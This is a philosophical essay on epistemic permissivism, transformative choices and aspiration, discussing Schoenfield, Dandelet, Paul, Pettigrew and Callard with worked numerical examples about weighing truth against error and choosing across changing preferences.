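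In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield points out that people often rely on judgements of this kind. A philosopher who disagrees with a palaeontologist about dinosaurs should defer, because the palaeontologist has more of the relevant evidence. But the philosopher needs some view about what is relevant. Knowing how grocery stores in Ohio are laid out doesn't make anyone a better judge of dinosaurs, but a person with strange enough standards might think it does.

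The same distinction explains how doctors could have good reason to introduce dummy pills even if coherent reasoners always approve of themselves. A coherent reasoner who had already assigned a probability to the placebo effect would have planned what to conclude from discovering it, and introducing dummy pills would just carry out that plan. The apparently new rule for testing drugs would follow from an unchanged way of weighing evidence. Real researchers rarely have such a complete plan. They may not have thought of a possibility before encountering it, and the calculations above give no way to assign a probability to something nobody has thought of.

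### What a mistake costs

So far the two people with different probabilities have agreed on what accuracy is. People can also differ in how they weigh truth against error, which is the number *w* from the scoring of theorems. If suspending judgement scores 0, believing a claim with probability *p* scores *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, so believing is better than suspending judgement whenever *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*).

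Sophia Dandelet, a philosopher who discussed this kind of standard in 2023, takes her example from *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane and Elizabeth have the same evidence that Mr Darcy deliberately wronged Mr Wickham. Elizabeth believes he did, but Jane thinks the evidence isn't good enough yet. Suppose they both put the probability at 0.7. For Jane, who is intellectually cautious, *w* is 4, so she needs a probability above 0.8. Believing would be worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 to her, so she suspends judgement. For Elizabeth, *w* is 1.5, so she needs a probability above only 0.6. Believing is worth 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 to her, so she believes.

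Each woman rates her own response above the other's. Jane thinks Elizabeth is taking a bad risk, and Elizabeth thinks Jane is passing up a good one. More evidence might lead them to agree about this claim by pushing its probability above 0.8 or below 0.6. But they would still disagree about how much evidence is enough, so they would disagree again over the next claim with a probability of 0.7.

### Why not take the other pill?

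Schoenfield defends *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. The opposite view, *uniqueness*, says it never does. She finds uniqueness hard to believe partly because it requires exact thresholds. Someone who has seen only black ravens may at some point reasonably conclude that all ravens are black, but it is implausible that everyone who reasons well would conclude that 28 ravens are enough and 27 are not.

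Roger White objects that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits a person either to believe a claim or to deny it. She can examine the evidence and reach a conclusion, or she can take a randomly chosen pill that will make her believe or deny the claim. A permissivist has to say that either method will give her a rational belief, and White asks why she should then bother with the evidence.

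Schoenfield answers that it depends on the person's epistemic standards, meaning a function from bodies of evidence to beliefs that the person regards as a good way of reaching the truth. If a pill changes the person's belief but not her standards, her new belief may conflict with those standards, so she now expects it to be less accurate. If the pill changes her standards too, she will be satisfied with her belief afterwards, but she now expects the new standards to lead her to the truth less reliably than her present ones. Either way, she has a reason to refuse the pill and look at the evidence, even if she admits that other people reason perfectly well by other standards.

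This answer relies on immodesty. It doesn't require a neutral argument that a person's own standards are better, and Schoenfield concedes that there isn't one. She says defenders of uniqueness are no better off, because they can't show that their standards are the only rational ones without using those standards. Demanding independent support for a person's most basic standards would lead to scepticism about everything.

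Schoenfield's standards can differ in many ways, including how they weigh believing truths against avoiding errors. When that is the only difference, Schoenfield's answer has to change slightly. Jane and Elizabeth agree that Elizabeth's belief has a 0.7 probability of being true. Jane would still refuse a pill that gave her Elizabeth's standard, because she doesn't think a 70% chance of being right is worth a 30% chance of being wrong.

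In *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, Robert Mark Simpson (2017) argues that Schoenfield has only moved the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. A person who judges everything by her own standards must judge that other standards lead to less accurate beliefs. Simpson asks how she can then say that someone who uses them is not making a mistake. He thinks people who knowingly accept a less accurate method deserve some blame, and that nobody deserves blame for doing what is permissible.

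Simpson illustrates the tension with a bet. Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.6 but thinks it would be just as rational to give it 0.2. Someone offers her a bet that doubles her stake if the claim is true. She expects to gain 20 cents on every dollar using 0.6, but would expect to lose 60 cents using 0.2. Schoenfield could reply that Ann should use 0.6 because her standards recommend it. Simpson worries that Ann would then no longer be treating 0.2 as equally rational.

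The reply may be good enough when the difference is small. After eight red balls in ten, the person whose λ is 10 expects someone whose λ is 2 to receive a penalty only 0.01 higher than her own. She can consistently think him slightly less accurate without accusing him of irrationality. This is harder to say about someone who gives 0.2 where she gives 0.6, whose penalty she expects to be 0.16 higher than her own.

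Simpson keeps the appeal to standards but connects them to people's cognitive abilities. A set of standards may reliably lead one person to the truth but serve another badly, because they are good at different things. For example, someone with a good memory for detail might do well to weigh dozens of small clues, while someone who keeps losing track might do better to rely on the two or three strongest. Each can then have a reason to use her own standards without thinking they are better for everyone. This account seems plausible for methods whose results people can check. It is less helpful for Jane and Elizabeth, who could have identical abilities and still disagree about how bad it is to be wrong.

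### Valued for everyone, or only for people like oneself?

Dandelet asks how Jane would have to regard her own standard for this defence to work. A pill that replaced the standard would change what she cares about most deeply when she forms beliefs, so Dandelet treats taking the pill as a transformative choice, a choice to undergo something that will change one's core preferences.

Merely preferring one balance to another does not justify refusing. Dandelet imagines that Elizabeth is inclined to be adventurous but considers this rash, believing that it gives too little importance to avoiding error. A pedlar offers her a pill that will make her suspend judgement about Mr Darcy and bring her inclinations into line with her considered view. She can't justify refusing the pill by saying that it conflicts with her present inclinations, because she already thinks they are wrong. Her standard gives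 her a reason to refuse a pill only if she endorses that standard on reflection.

People who endorse a value may think either that everyone ought to share it or that it is right for themselves and others like them. Dandelet argues that a permissivist faces a problem in both cases.

If Jane thinks everyone ought to give error the weight she gives it, she must think Elizabeth is making a mistake. She then believes there is one best response to the evidence, which is close to what defenders of uniqueness believe. A permissivist could still say Jane is wrong about this and both women are rational. But then the permissivist is explaining why people refuse the pill by saying they mistakenly believe in something like uniqueness, and she could have given that explanation without mentioning standards.

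If Jane thinks instead that her standard is right only for people like her, she needs to explain what makes those people different. Dandelet says it would be unreasonable to think that only people with brown hair have reason to care about their friends, because nothing about hair could explain that. Some values do have such an explanation. A woman may think that philosophy is the right life for her but not for her sister, because her own life is about philosophy. People might also say that they would no longer be themselves without their religious or political convictions. But not every small change of belief would plausibly make someone a different person. Jane would hardly become one if she needed slightly less evidence to believe that Mr Darcy was guilty.

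Dandelet doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble, and there may be a better explanation than personal identity. A judge, for instance, may need to be more cautious than a detective because a judge's mistake can send an innocent person to prison, while a detective usually needs some hunch to start working. That explains why people in different jobs might require different amounts of evidence before they act. But it relies on practical consequences, and White asked for a reason that comes from caring about the truth.

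### Caring about truth without weighing it

Dandelet thinks both difficulties arise because Schoenfield's defenders treat a concern for truth as a way of valuing outcomes, adding points for true beliefs and subtracting them for false ones. She instead compares a concern for truth to loving someone. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and he first considers whether morality allows him to favour his wife. He saves her, but Williams says he has had "one thought too many". A man who loved her as most people want to be loved would see that she was in danger and go to help, and he would be content to be someone who doesn't stop to ask.

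Dandelet suggests that people who care about truth ignore certain considerations in the same way and approve of themselves for doing so. For example, a woman who became an agnostic after studying the evidence might hear about Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet whatever the evidence, because the possible reward is infinite. She may be unable to find any fault in the argument, yet she has no wish to talk herself into belief and is even a little proud of that. When she considers whether God exists, she pays attention to the evidence, and the benefits of believing don't sway her.

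She can therefore refuse a pill without thinking that her balance of truth and error is the best one, or even that she has one. She also doesn't need an opinion on whether the evidence permits more than one response. Dandelet adds that her account may explain what is wrong with wishful thinking. Wishful thinkers sometimes end up with a belief that fits the evidence, so the fault can't always lie in the belief. It may lie in letting something other than evidence influence them. She presents this as a sketch that needs more defence.

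The account works well against bribes and threats. It also explains why someone would refuse a pill chosen at random, since the evidence gives them no reason to take it. But people sometimes question their standards because they care about the truth. Suppose Jane looks back over a hundred unrelated claims on which she suspended judgement, each with a probability of 0.7, and finds that about seventy were true. She had expected this, so she hasn't learned that she misjudged the evidence. Even so, she may wonder whether she has been too cautious. Believing all hundred would have been worth 70 − 4 × 30 = −50 by her own standard and 70 − 1.5 × 30 = 25 by Elizabeth's.

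Nobody is bribing Jane, and the probability of 0.7 already reflects the evidence about each claim. Dandelet's account explains why Jane should ignore the pedlar, but it doesn't settle whether avoiding thirty errors is worth missing seventy truths. Dandelet could fairly answer that she set out to explain why people refuse to switch without new evidence, not when a balance between the two needs revising.

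If a husband asks whether continuing to love his wife serves his interests, he has already lost some of the love he is asking about. Dandelet suspects that many deep commitments are like this, in which case people can't decide whether to keep them by weighing the advantages and disadvantages. That is convincing about marriage, and about someone who asks whether they would be better off if they stopped caring about the truth. It is less convincing about Jane's number, because she can ask whether 4 is too high without caring any less about the truth, and might not have asked if she had cared less.

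## Can a choice that changes one's preferences be judged by the preferences one has now?

Dandelet took the idea of a transformative choice from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with an invitation to become a vampire. One painless bite would turn you into a graceful, powerful creature that drinks blood. Your friends have all accepted. They say they love their new lives, and that you can't understand them while you are human. The thought of drinking blood disgusts you now, but you expect you would enjoy it as a vampire.

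Nobody faces this choice, but Paul thinks people considering having a child are in much the same position. They don't know what being a parent will be like, and they expect it to change what they care about. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) gives her definitions. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it teaches only by going through something of that kind. It is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's point of view and fundamental preferences.

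These changes often come together, but they create separate problems. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't say how much she will like it, though tasting it will hardly change her values. A police recruit may know from watching colleagues exactly how the job will change her values. She can say how much she will like the job, but she rates it differently now, and she has to decide which rating to use.

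### What a prospective parent cannot know

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good and how likely each outcome is, and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. People who are deciding whether to have a child mainly want to know what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know this before having a child.
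4. So they can't put even an approximate value on that outcome.
5. So they can't choose rationally in this way, whether they decide for or against a child.

Paul supports the third step with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul thinks a person without children is in Mary's position, and that looking after nieces and nephews doesn't help. Special rules for deciding in ignorance don't help either. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but to apply it a person must still say how bad the worst outcome would be.

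Critics reply that people can be uncertain about their future feelings and values just as they can about anything else. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that someone who has never met a shark can still rationally prefer not to be mauled by one. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) adds that people resemble each other, so a prospective parent can learn from others' experiences. Suppose she concludes from surveys of similar people that she has a 70% chance of rating parenthood at 9 out of 10 and a 30% chance of rating it at 2. Her expected rating is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which she can calculate without knowing what a 9 feels like.

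Paul replies that a person who decides by surveys is no longer deciding by imagining her own future, so the choice isn't authentically hers. The surveys may also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports an example from Sarah Moss, in which half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know which group she will be in can't just use the figure of one half. But people who rely on medical statistics face the same difficulty, and we don't conclude that they can't choose a treatment rationally. There is also some evidence that people can predict their reactions to transformative experiences better than Paul thinks. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about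 transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

The reply therefore seems good where many people have already made the change, but it is less useful to the first person to make one. It also doesn't solve the other problem, because the 9 and the 2 are ratings the woman would give as a parent. Even if she were certain she would give the 9, she might now rate the same life at 4.

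### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that a person instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. If she does, she can choose it for the sake of the discovery, whether it turns out well or badly. She wouldn't need to judge the change an improvement first, so Paul in effect denies the first step of the argument that nobody changes a standard on rational grounds.

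Villiger says the proposal has found little favour. Paul holds that the experience of parenthood could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything a person knows about it in advance, and critics ask why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovering it. They also ask where the value of discovery lies. If it lies in the experience of discovering, a person can't know it in advance any more than the rest of the experience. If it lies elsewhere, it is one more consideration to weigh against the unknown. Agnes Callard, who has a different account of how people acquire values, presses the objection that someone choosing between two transformative lives, such as parenthood and a religious order, will discover something either way.

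There is a more basic difficulty with appealing to curiosity when the choice is between two sets of preferences, because curiosity is itself a present preference. A person who becomes a vampire out of curiosity has still judged the change by her present preferences, but has selected one that favours it. She still has to weigh her curiosity against her disgust. What she discovers will not settle the matter either, because she will assess it with a vampire's preferences.

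### Two sets of preferences and one decision

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to prefer time with their children to time with their friends, and he thought the same might happen to him. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values a person in this position should use to decide.

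In one of his examples, the person choosing knows how her values would change. Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work, and the conservation job would suit her well, whereas she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she trains for the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation would now. Her present values favour conservation, but her later ones would favour the police. She already has the relevant information, so learning more won't help her choose.

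A change of standards has the same form as a choice that changes one's preferences. A mathematician who voted against machine-checked proofs at thirty and later came to approve of them might have predicted that her profession would change her mind, but that prediction would not have settled how she should vote.

Aneri could follow only her present preferences. Villiger notes that on the standard theory, as some of Paul's critics describe it, this is all that rational choice requires. But Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it now, though he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If only present preferences count, he should sign the agreement without giving any weight to what he will want later. Following only later preferences is no better, because it would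 require a person to accept any change that was sure to leave her pleased with it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests, as a compromise, that a person should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. Each self rates the life it is living, and the person chooses the life with the highest weighted average rating.

Suppose that Ruth, who has no children, rates staying childless at 6 and becoming a parent at 4. If she becomes a parent, her values will change and she will rate that life at 9. Ignore her past selves, and give her present self a weight of α and her later self a weight of 1 − α. If she stays childless, her values stay the same, so both selves rate that life at 6 and so does the average. The average for parenthood is

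4α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 5α

which is more than 6 when α is below 0.6. With equal weights, parenthood wins by 6.5 to 6. If her present self gets a weight of 0.8, childlessness wins by 6 to 5.

So Ruth needs a value for α. Pettigrew treats this as a separate question, which takes up the second half of his book. Ruth can't answer it just by consulting her selves, because her present self might well set α at 1 and her later self might set it at 0. They would then repeat their disagreement about parenthood as a disagreement about weights, much as Kuhn's scientists would repeat theirs if they tried to choose between accuracy and simplicity by looking at their records.

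### Comparing a four with a nine

The calculation also assumes that a point represents the same strength of desire for both selves. One way to find Ruth's ratings is to offer her gambles. On her scale, 10 is the best life she can imagine and 0 is the worst. If she finds a childless life exactly as appealing as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best life and a 40% chance of the worst, she rates the childless life at 6. The same method works for her later self. But it only places each outcome between the best and worst lives that one self can imagine. It doesn't show whether those extremes matter as much to the later self as to the present one.

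Suppose we halve the later self's scale, so that her 9 becomes 4.5. She has all the same preferences as before, and would accept all the same gambles. But the average for parenthood is now

4α + 4.5(1 − α) = 4.5 − 0.5α

which is never more than 4.5. Childlessness, at 6, wins for every value of α. A change of units has reversed the verdict for anyone who gave the present self a weight below 0.6.

The zero point matters too. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and one of them adds ten points to all her ratings, every restaurant's average rises equally, and the same one still comes out best. But Ruth's parent self exists only if she has a child, so adding ten points to that self's ratings raises the average for parenthood and leaves childlessness at 6. Pettigrew therefore requires the two scales to have the same zero as well as the same unit.

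He considers several ways to line them up. One is to set everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. He rejects this because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining new horrors. Say Michael rates a lemon ice cream at 0.5, halfway between his worst and best outcomes. He then imagines a life as far below his old worst outcome as his best outcome is above it. That life becomes the new 0, and the ice cream rises to 0.75, though he likes it no more than before.

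Another way is to look for things whose value hasn't changed. If Aneri joins the police, she may still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount. That would fix the unit but not the zero, because every complete life she can rate includes a career, and she now rates the careers differently.

Pettigrew settles on what he calls the matching intervals solution. Once Ruth is a parent, she might judge that she values parenthood more than she used to, by as much as the gap she used to see between living near her friends and living far from them. If that gap was 5 points on her old scale, her rating of parenthood rises from 4 to 9. If the increase is only a tenth of that gap, her rating rises to 4.5. A second comparison, about some other outcome, fixes the rest of the scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons.

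Perhaps the old and new preferences can be compared, but the later Ruth is best placed to do it, because she remembers the old ones and has the new ones. The present Ruth has to decide before then, so she must predict the comparison or ask parents who resemble her. Their memories may be unreliable if the change that made them love their children also altered their sense of how much their friends used to matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has objected that Pettigrew assumes these comparisons are meaningful and treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The encyclopedia mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are hard to make.

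How a person describes the outcomes also affects the result. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and supposes that his preferences would shift as he learned more about her. If he describes the outcome simply as being Sophie's parent, adoption beats not adopting 2 to 1. If he gives equal weight to his selves at three times and includes whether she is an introvert, adoption loses 0 to 1. He answers that the description should include everything that any of his past, present or future selves cares about. This rule is sensible, but Paul's worry about ignorance applies to it, because Ruth would have to list what she would care about as a parent, including things that have never occurred to her.

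### When old and new preferences agree

Ruth doesn't need any of this if her present and future selves prefer the same option. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail will change him in this way. He wants the change now and will be content with it afterwards, so he has good reason to see more of her whatever weights or scales we use. Many changes of standard are like this. For example, medical researchers who adopted dummy pills could approve of them by both their original aim and the rule they ended up with.

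Averaging the ratings of a person's present and future selves can hide agreement between them, so it is worth checking for agreement first. Suppose Ruth now rates childlessness at 6 and parenthood at 7. If she becomes a parent, she will rate childlessness at 2 and parenthood at 4.5. If she stays childless, she will still rate childlessness at 6 and still prefer parenthood. With equal weights for her present and future selves, Pettigrew's rule gives parenthood 5.75, the average of 7 and 4.5, and childlessness 6. Under the rule she should therefore stay childless, although she prefers parenthood now and would prefer it later whichever she chose.

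Pettigrew could reply that the later Ruth will be harder to satisfy, which is a real disadvantage. That may be true if the ratings measure satisfaction, but people generally give lower marks when their standards rise. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's examples, is deciding whether to write a novel. She knows that writing it will raise her literary standards, and that the book will meet her present standards but not the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Suppose she now rates writing the novel at 7 and not writing it at 5, but would rate writing it at 3 once she had done so. Under the rule, she should write it only if her present self gets more than half the weight.

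A lower mark from a stricter judge doesn't mean the novel has become worse. Cheragh might reasonably count her better judgement as a gain from writing, even though it is also why she is disappointed. Anyone who averages marks across a change of standards should first check whether the marks fell because the work was poor or because the marking got stricter.

### Is approval afterwards evidence?

One possible objection to treating Ruth's two selves as equals is that one of them has tried both lives. John Stuart Mill relied on this thought in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he proposed deciding which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who have experienced both. In his view, if all or almost all of them firmly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it, that pleasure is the better one. Mill says that a fool or a pig who disagrees with Socrates knows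 only one side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

Asking people who have experienced both sides works well when the change taught them something. People who can read can remember being unable to, and hardly any wish they had never learned. But the test assumes that the change gave the judges knowledge without impairing their judgement. Suppose your friends have become vampires. They know both sides as well as Mill's Socrates does, and they all prefer being vampires, but the bite may have caused that preference.

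Pettigrew gives a more troubling case. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove the risk. She wants to wait, but she knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have given her a different child. Her future approval is almost certain and sincere, but it gives her no reason to conceive now.

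Governments face the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", policies that steer people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, because they leave people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Sunstein later worried that a nudge into a transformative choice may pass this test only because it changed the person's values. The same worry is a reason for caution when an AI model endorses its own training.

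The formula for odds that Salmon applied to scientific theories shows how strongly people's approval of a change supports the claim that it was good. Suppose a change can be judged by something other than approval, such as whether a savings scheme kept people out of poverty, and you start out thinking it is as likely to be good as bad. If 90% of people approve of good changes and 30% approve of bad ones, one person's approval triples the odds that the change is good, raising the probability to 75%. If 99% approve of good changes and 95% approve of bad ones, approval raises the probability only to about 51%. Disapproval is much more informative in that case. It is five times as likely after a bad change as after a good one, so it lowers the probability to about 17%. When a change tends to make people like it, one would therefore do best to seek out people who went through it and disapprove.

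Mill saw that some people who have known higher pleasures sink into lower ones. He explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher kind, which he compared to a tender plant. That may often be true. But the supporters of any change can say something similar about its critics, and a vampire who longed to be human again would no doubt hear that he had never been a proper vampire. So the conditions for trusting a judge should not depend on which side she takes. Here are some candidates:

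- *She remembers the other side.* She can describe her old preferences in terms that people who still have them would accept.
- *She could have disapproved.* Some people who make the change regret it, and they are mostly those for whom it went badly.
- *Approval is lopsided.* People who refused the change, or made the opposite one, are not equally pleased with what they did.
- *She didn't select herself.* Her verdict does not merely reflect that she was keener on the change than most people to begin with.
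- *She can point to something.* At least some of her reasons are facts that a person with the old preferences can check.

Deborah's approval fails the second condition. It also fails the third, because she would have loved the other child just as much. Learning to read meets all the conditions. Parenthood meets the third less well, because many people are happy with children and many are happy without. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul and Healy, 2013), quoted in Public Radio East's *Is Having a Child a Rational Decision* (2013), concludes that such people should be thankful for their good luck rather than congratulate themselves on a wise decision. That goes a little too far, since some of them may have judged correctly how people like them tend to fare. But their happiness is poor evidence that the other choice would have been a mistake.

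The last condition is the hardest to apply. At sixty, the mathematician can report how well machine-checked theorems have stood up, which would have interested her at thirty. But if she says she no longer sees why anybody wanted to understand proofs, her younger self can't check this against anything she accepts. The change may reflect wisdom, or only the effect of thirty years without readable proofs. A person who insists on reasons she can already appreciate will sometimes refuse changes she would have been right to make, but without that requirement she has little protection against a change that would have won her over whatever its merits.

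### What the argument proves

Ruth should stay childless according to her present preferences but have a child according to her later ones. A weighted average of the two also gives her an answer, once she has chosen the weights and put both sets of preferences on a common scale. She can give reasons for each answer, but each depends on a standpoint. The part of Paul's argument about changing preferences shows that Ruth can't remove this dependence by gathering more facts.

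A person can still use his present preferences to judge a choice that would change them. Suppose a pacifist is offered a drug that would make him enjoy fighting, and he knows that he would be glad afterwards to have taken it. He can still refuse because people would get hurt. That reason comes from his present values and would not move the man he might become, but it is a good reason for him. To conclude that he can't choose rationally, one would have to assume that a reason counts only if both his present and future selves would accept it. People don't demand that of their other decisions, and they rarely wait for their opponents to agree before they act.

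The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit went further than Paul. She distinguished choosing for reasons from "picking", as a shopper does when she takes one of several identical cans of soup. She thought that we may have to pick even our values, because justifying them by those same values would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that people choose their basic canons of morality, logic and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". This may describe someone who has no values yet, but Ruth isn't indifferent between her options. She rates one life at 6 and the other at 4, and she can say why, but she lacks a reason independent of her present self, her later self and any mixture of the two.

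Paul's own claim was narrower from the start. Paul (2012), in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational*, says that decision theory can handle the problem if people change how they decide, and that the difficulty is for the common picture of how they make such choices. Friedman likewise points out that decision theory permits people to act on whatever consistent preferences they have. Acting on her present preferences lets Ruth decide rationally, but it gives her no way to find out whether those preferences are themselves the problem, which may be what she most wants to know.

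Ullmann-Margalit advised people in this position to make the break with their old life smaller and keep a way back. For example, a couple can live together before they marry. If they dislike it, they have learned something by the preferences they started with. But if they like it, they have to ask whether marriage already suited them or living together has begun to change them into people it suits.

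## Can one reason towards a value one does not yet hold?

A couple who live together before they marry are partway between the people who moved in and the married people they may become. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks that most large changes of value happen gradually like this. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit make such changes look irrational by treating a long process as a single decision. According to a piece in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *Aspiration*, they still assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the gradual, deliberate effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully hold.

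Callard thinks few people deciding whether to have a child ever face a choice like Ruth's, between two fixed sets of preferences. As Krista Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, someone thinking about parenthood watches other people's children, reads and daydreams, often in fits and starts, before she finally says "let's go for it". By then she has already begun to acquire a parent's preferences, and she can draw on them when she decides. Callard therefore rejects the original argument's claim that a new standard can't supply grounds to someone who hasn't yet accepted it.

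Ben Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that parenthood fits this description badly. A babysitter can go home, but having a child is a leap no matter how long one prepares. One can more easily come to like music gradually, as the student in Callard's leading example tries to do.

### Taking a class in order to like music

The student, whom Hartman (2019) calls Gina in his review *Aspiration*, is taking a college course in music appreciation. Classical music means little to her, but she has glimpsed something in it and wishes she enjoyed it more. She pinches herself to stay awake through symphonies, promises herself chocolate, and imagines making a dramatic entrance at a concert hall. Callard contrasts her with a classmate, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Both students want a good grade, but only Brad would accept a way to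 get one without learning to appreciate music.

Suppose a friend asks Gina why she is listening to Brahms on a Friday night. If she says she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. If she talks about the intrinsic value of music, she claims to love it more than she does. In an interview that Leiter Reports (2018) excerpts, Callard calls such words "a little bit hollow", because Gina couldn't say much more if the friend pressed her. She can't give both answers either, since a person who already loved music would hardly need a class in appreciating it.

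Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, introduces a kind of reason for such cases. A proleptic, or anticipatory, reason has two faces. The proximate face is whatever appeals to Gina now, such as the grade or the wish to seem cultured. The distal face is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. She can state the first, though it embarrasses her a little, but she can describe the second only vaguely. So she acts on a reason that she knows is a defective version of one she hopes to grasp later.

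### Wanting to want

Gina's present desires do not seem to explain why she takes the music class, since Hartman points out that another psychology course would satisfy them much better. She does have a weak desire to hear music, but she could satisfy it by playing the few pieces she already likes. Callard argues that a desire explains why someone tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to strengthen it. Callard imagines Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, but Anne wants to appreciate music more, so only Anne has a reason to take the class.

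Callard thinks Anne differs from Sue by more than a second-order desire to like music. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) points out that the wish for discovery that Paul appeals to, which is also a second-order desire, is too general to explain why Anne chose music. A specific desire to like music would explain the choice, but then we can ask why she has it. Callard thinks the answer must mention the value of music, which Anne can't yet properly appreciate. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she says that such dissatisfaction with one's own motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire. She compares the aspirant to an arrow in flight, whose motion we can't capture by listing the positions it occupies.

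Many deliberate changes need no such explanation. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because she came to think that refusing the meat they had cooked made her a bad guest. She set out to enjoy meat as well as eat it. She already valued hospitality and could see in advance what the change was for, so she classes it as self-cultivation, not aspiration. When she entered a doctoral programme in classics, by contrast, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life.

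Ambition also differs from aspiration. Someone who sets out to make a million dollars believes he knows exactly what he will gain. If he succeeds, he will value the money for the same reasons he did when he was younger. But his ambition can turn into aspiration if he discovers that his career has more to offer than he had understood.

Other changes happen to people without their trying. Thomason describes someone who exercises early because she has no other free time, starts waking early on other days too, and is surprised to find that she has become a morning person. She can say what is good about being one, but she never tried to become one. Callard also excludes the young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" with no more specific aim. She includes undergraduates, however, even though many have never heard of philosophy when they arrive and leave caring about it. Colleges give them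 a wide choice of subjects, time to explore, and teachers who will help anyone who works at one of them.

### Teachers, small successes and divided minds

Gina doesn't grasp the value of music well enough to check her progress against it, so she needs a teacher. Callard thinks a college student is unlike both a young child, who can leave it to adults to know what the lessons are for, and a good shopper, who knows what he wants before he enters the shop. The student needs help to see the value, but nobody else can see it for her. The best teacher Callard ever had would often respond to a student's remark with "Another sentence." Callard would panic, and then find to her surprise that she had another sentence to say.

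People who know both the subject and the student can also judge from her work so far whether she is making progress. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes a passage from the book in which Callard says that they may eventually tell the student "try harder, you can do this" or "give up, this isn't working for you".

Small successes also guide Gina. She might learn to hear when a melody returns, then notice that it has changed, and then wonder why the composer changed it. She couldn't have asked that question in the first week. Callard compares such a goal to a blurry image that gradually comes into view. After translating thousands of pages, Callard began to feel that she was carrying an ancient world around with her, and she was grateful to the scribes who had copied its books. Those moments showed her what she had been working for, although she later left classics for philosophy.

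Gina still has her old outlook, from which the symphony is tedious and a film with friends would be a better way to spend Friday night. From the outlook she is trying to acquire, her boredom is a fault to correct rather than a reason to stay away. Callard calls this an intrinsic conflict and thinks deliberation can't settle it, because the two outlooks are too far apart for anyone to add up the reasons on both sides. If she is right, Pettigrew's weighted average would not help. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people settle such conflicts by endorsing one of their desires, but Hartman reports Callard's answer that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Callard thinks Gina resolves the conflict by aspiring, which means practising until the new outlook becomes her own.

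But Gina could also end the conflict by dropping the class and forgetting about music. Wolfson points out that Callard admits she hasn't explained how people come to favour one side, a gap he considers far more serious than she does. It matters to someone who is changing her standards because, if she can't settle the conflict by deliberating, the effort she puts into one side shows that she has taken it but not that she was right to do so.

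### Perhaps she is just interested in music

Wolfson mainly objects that Callard creates the puzzle by leaving out the student's interest in music. In his version, a woman hears a piece that absorbs her, or that both baffles and intrigues her. She reads a critic who evidently heard much more in it, and she takes a class to learn to hear it too. If someone asks why, she can say that music appeals to her, that she has been curious since that concert, or that other people seem to get more out of it than she does. She expects to have fuller reasons one day, but these are good reasons for a beginner, and her behaviour doesn't puzzle her. When the homework bores her, she reminds herself of what first attracted her to music.

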